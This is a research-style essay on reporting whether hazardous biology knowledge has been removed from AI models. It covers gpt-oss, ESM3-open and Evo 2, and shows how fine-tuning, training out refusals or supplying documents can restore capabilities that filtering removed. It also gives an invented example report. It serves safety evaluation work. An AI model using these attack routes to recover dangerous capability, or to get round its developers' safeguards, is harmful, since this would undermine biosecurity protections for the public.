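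On one such test, experts described laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and the model had to find the error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with doctorates. No tested model reached it, but with 52 questions, a score near the threshold has a standard error of about seven points. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, every model scored above the 80th percentile of experts (63%), though none reached the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Someone still has to judge what these mixed results mean for a novice with harmful intentions.

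In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) also concluded that OpenAI's gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. Added risk is easier to test than absolute risk, but they warn that a series of small steps, each adding little risk over the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level.

### A model wording

A developer could report a clean result like this. The figures are invented.

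> On 1 December 2026, the developer tested Model X for knowledge of hazardous biology with 4,000 unpublished four-option questions. The blank was a model of the same size and design, trained without the hazardous text and fine-tuned in the same way. Testers with access to the weights spent 240 hours on each model, using worked examples, optimised prompts and perturbed activations. Model X then scored 35.4%, the blank 35.0% and the original model 65.0%. The same methods recovered 80% of the knowledge hidden in a positive control. After correction for this recovery rate, the test could detect a residue of 15% of the knowledge that separates the original model from the blank, and the result puts Model X's residue below 9% with 95% confidence. The developer had set the largest tolerable residue at 20%. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed text raised both Model X and the blank to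 50%, at a cost of $45 for Model X and $46 for the blank. Ten runs of each could have detected a cost saving of about 14%. Nobody has established how much of this knowledge would help an attacker, so the result does not show that Model X is safe to release. The tests did not give the model documents or a search tool.

The nearly equal costs in the second paragraph are evidence that little of the old knowledge remains. But they are also low enough that anyone with the data can restore the capability.

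The bound of 9% assumes that scores rise in proportion to knowledge, and that any knowledge left in Model X is hidden no better than the positive control's was. A calibration curve would replace the first assumption with a measurement. The second is harder to test, so the statement has to include what the control was and how its knowledge was hidden.

Kaur proposes a similar template for reporting clean results in tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. The template includes the exact counts, what counts as one trial, the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, how often the procedure succeeds on a positive control, and which claim the result supports. Kaur argues that laboratories already have this information when they run a test. A removal claim also requires a suitable blank, which few developers have.

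Naming the test matters because a bound applies only to questions like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The prompts within each set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the prompts represent real attacks. But without evidence connecting two kinds of prompt, zero failures on one kind places no limit on failures on the other.

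The date matters because attacks and the available alternatives change. While OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss for release, outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available to them. After SecureBio finished, but before OpenAI released gpt-oss, two newer open models came out that were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology.

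### What developers have published

OpenAI does not claim that gpt-oss lacks hazardous knowledge. The model card reports that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, especially about biosecurity. The card's account of the pretraining data gives no figure for how much text the filters removed or missed. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

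OpenAI's main claim is that gpt-oss stays below the "High" level even after a determined attacker has fine-tuned it. OpenAI discloses much more about this test than about the filter. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, search the web and answer biology questions, including those in WMDP. The fine-tuned model scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI adopted 11 and listed the most urgent ones it had rejected.

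This is a stronger test of fine-tuning than most unlearning papers include. But the attackers did not train on the documents the filter had removed, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding them back might have raised the model's capability further.

Wallace and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of halving the biology data for gpt-oss. They trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared the two. The models have similar general ability, but o4-mini's developers had not reduced its biology data in this way. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. They suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. However, they stated no margin for the comparison, and the two models may differ in many other ways, so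 a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also can't show what the filter for hazardous text achieved, because halving the ordinary biology data is a different intervention.

The model card reports no success on any of the five simulated networks used to test cybersecurity, with 30 runs of each. Zero successes in five networks is compatible with success on up to 45% of similar networks, by the formula for a run of failures. OpenAI notes that its cybersecurity results probably understate what the model can do with better tools or elicitation.

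Developers of biological models have made more direct claims about removal. ESM3-open generates and analyses proteins, and the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the model's developers removed data on viruses and on some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. To measure the effect, they trained a second model with the same amount of computation but without these precautions. The filtered model was much worse than the second at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as good for other proteins.

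The second model is a proper positive control, which gpt-oss lacks. It shows that filtering changed the capability and that the test was sensitive enough to detect the change. It does not show how much viral knowledge remains, because ESM3-open may have learned about viruses from related proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues' largest models did.

The developers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. When they prompted the model to produce proteins from human viruses, its output matched the real sequences about as closely as expected by chance. They concluded that the exclusion effectively prevents Evo 2 from generating human viruses. The result supports a narrower claim, that the prompts they tried did not draw out the capability.

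Later tests found that this claim does not extend to fine-tuning. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Princeton University, Scale AI and other organisations, reports that a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 regained the capability within 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on a single H100 processor. The researchers suggest that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers. Fast learning is weak evidence for that, however, because a model that never had the knowledge can also learn quickly. Maiwald and colleagues say of another fine-tuning study of Evo 2 that, without an unfiltered version, nobody knows how well the model would have performed if its developers had not filtered the data.

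| | gpt-oss | ESM3-open | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material left out | Harmful text, especially on biosecurity | Viral data and some proteins from listed pathogens | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| Comparison for the effect of removal | o4-mini, for the halved biology data only | Matched model without the precautions | No unfiltered version |
| Main result | Below "High" after fine-tuning | Much worse on viral mutations | Near chance on human viral proteins |
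| Fine-tuning | By the developer, with a budget above $1 million | Not part of the claim | By outside researchers, in under an hour |

Each of these claims covers part of the model wording. OpenAI's is the most informative about attackers, and ESM3-open's is the most informative about the filter's effect. Neither gives a limit of detection for residual knowledge, so a reader can't tell from either result how much could remain.

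### Knowledge that the user supplies

Even a perfect bound on stored knowledge would not cover what a model can do with information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. They tested each model without the abstracts and then with them.

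Both the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, with or without filtering. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences they tested worked. An attacker with the weights can do both, so a developer who reports the two attacks separately may make the model look safer than it is.

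In reply to the first result, O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find a document containing the answer can read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for these questions, which anyone could answer from a short passage, but less convincing when the useful information is spread over fifty technical papers that contradict one another, or when an experiment has failed and the attacker needs to know which paper explains why. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their fine-tuned biology model came from its willingness to answer and its use of a web browser. Attackers already had access to the web, but the finding does not show how much better a novice would do with the model than with the browser alone.

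Only an experiment that gives one group of people the documents and another group the same documents plus the model could settle that. Until then, a removal claim should state whether the testers allowed documents and search tools. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a developer could filter the model's training data, then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted researchers.
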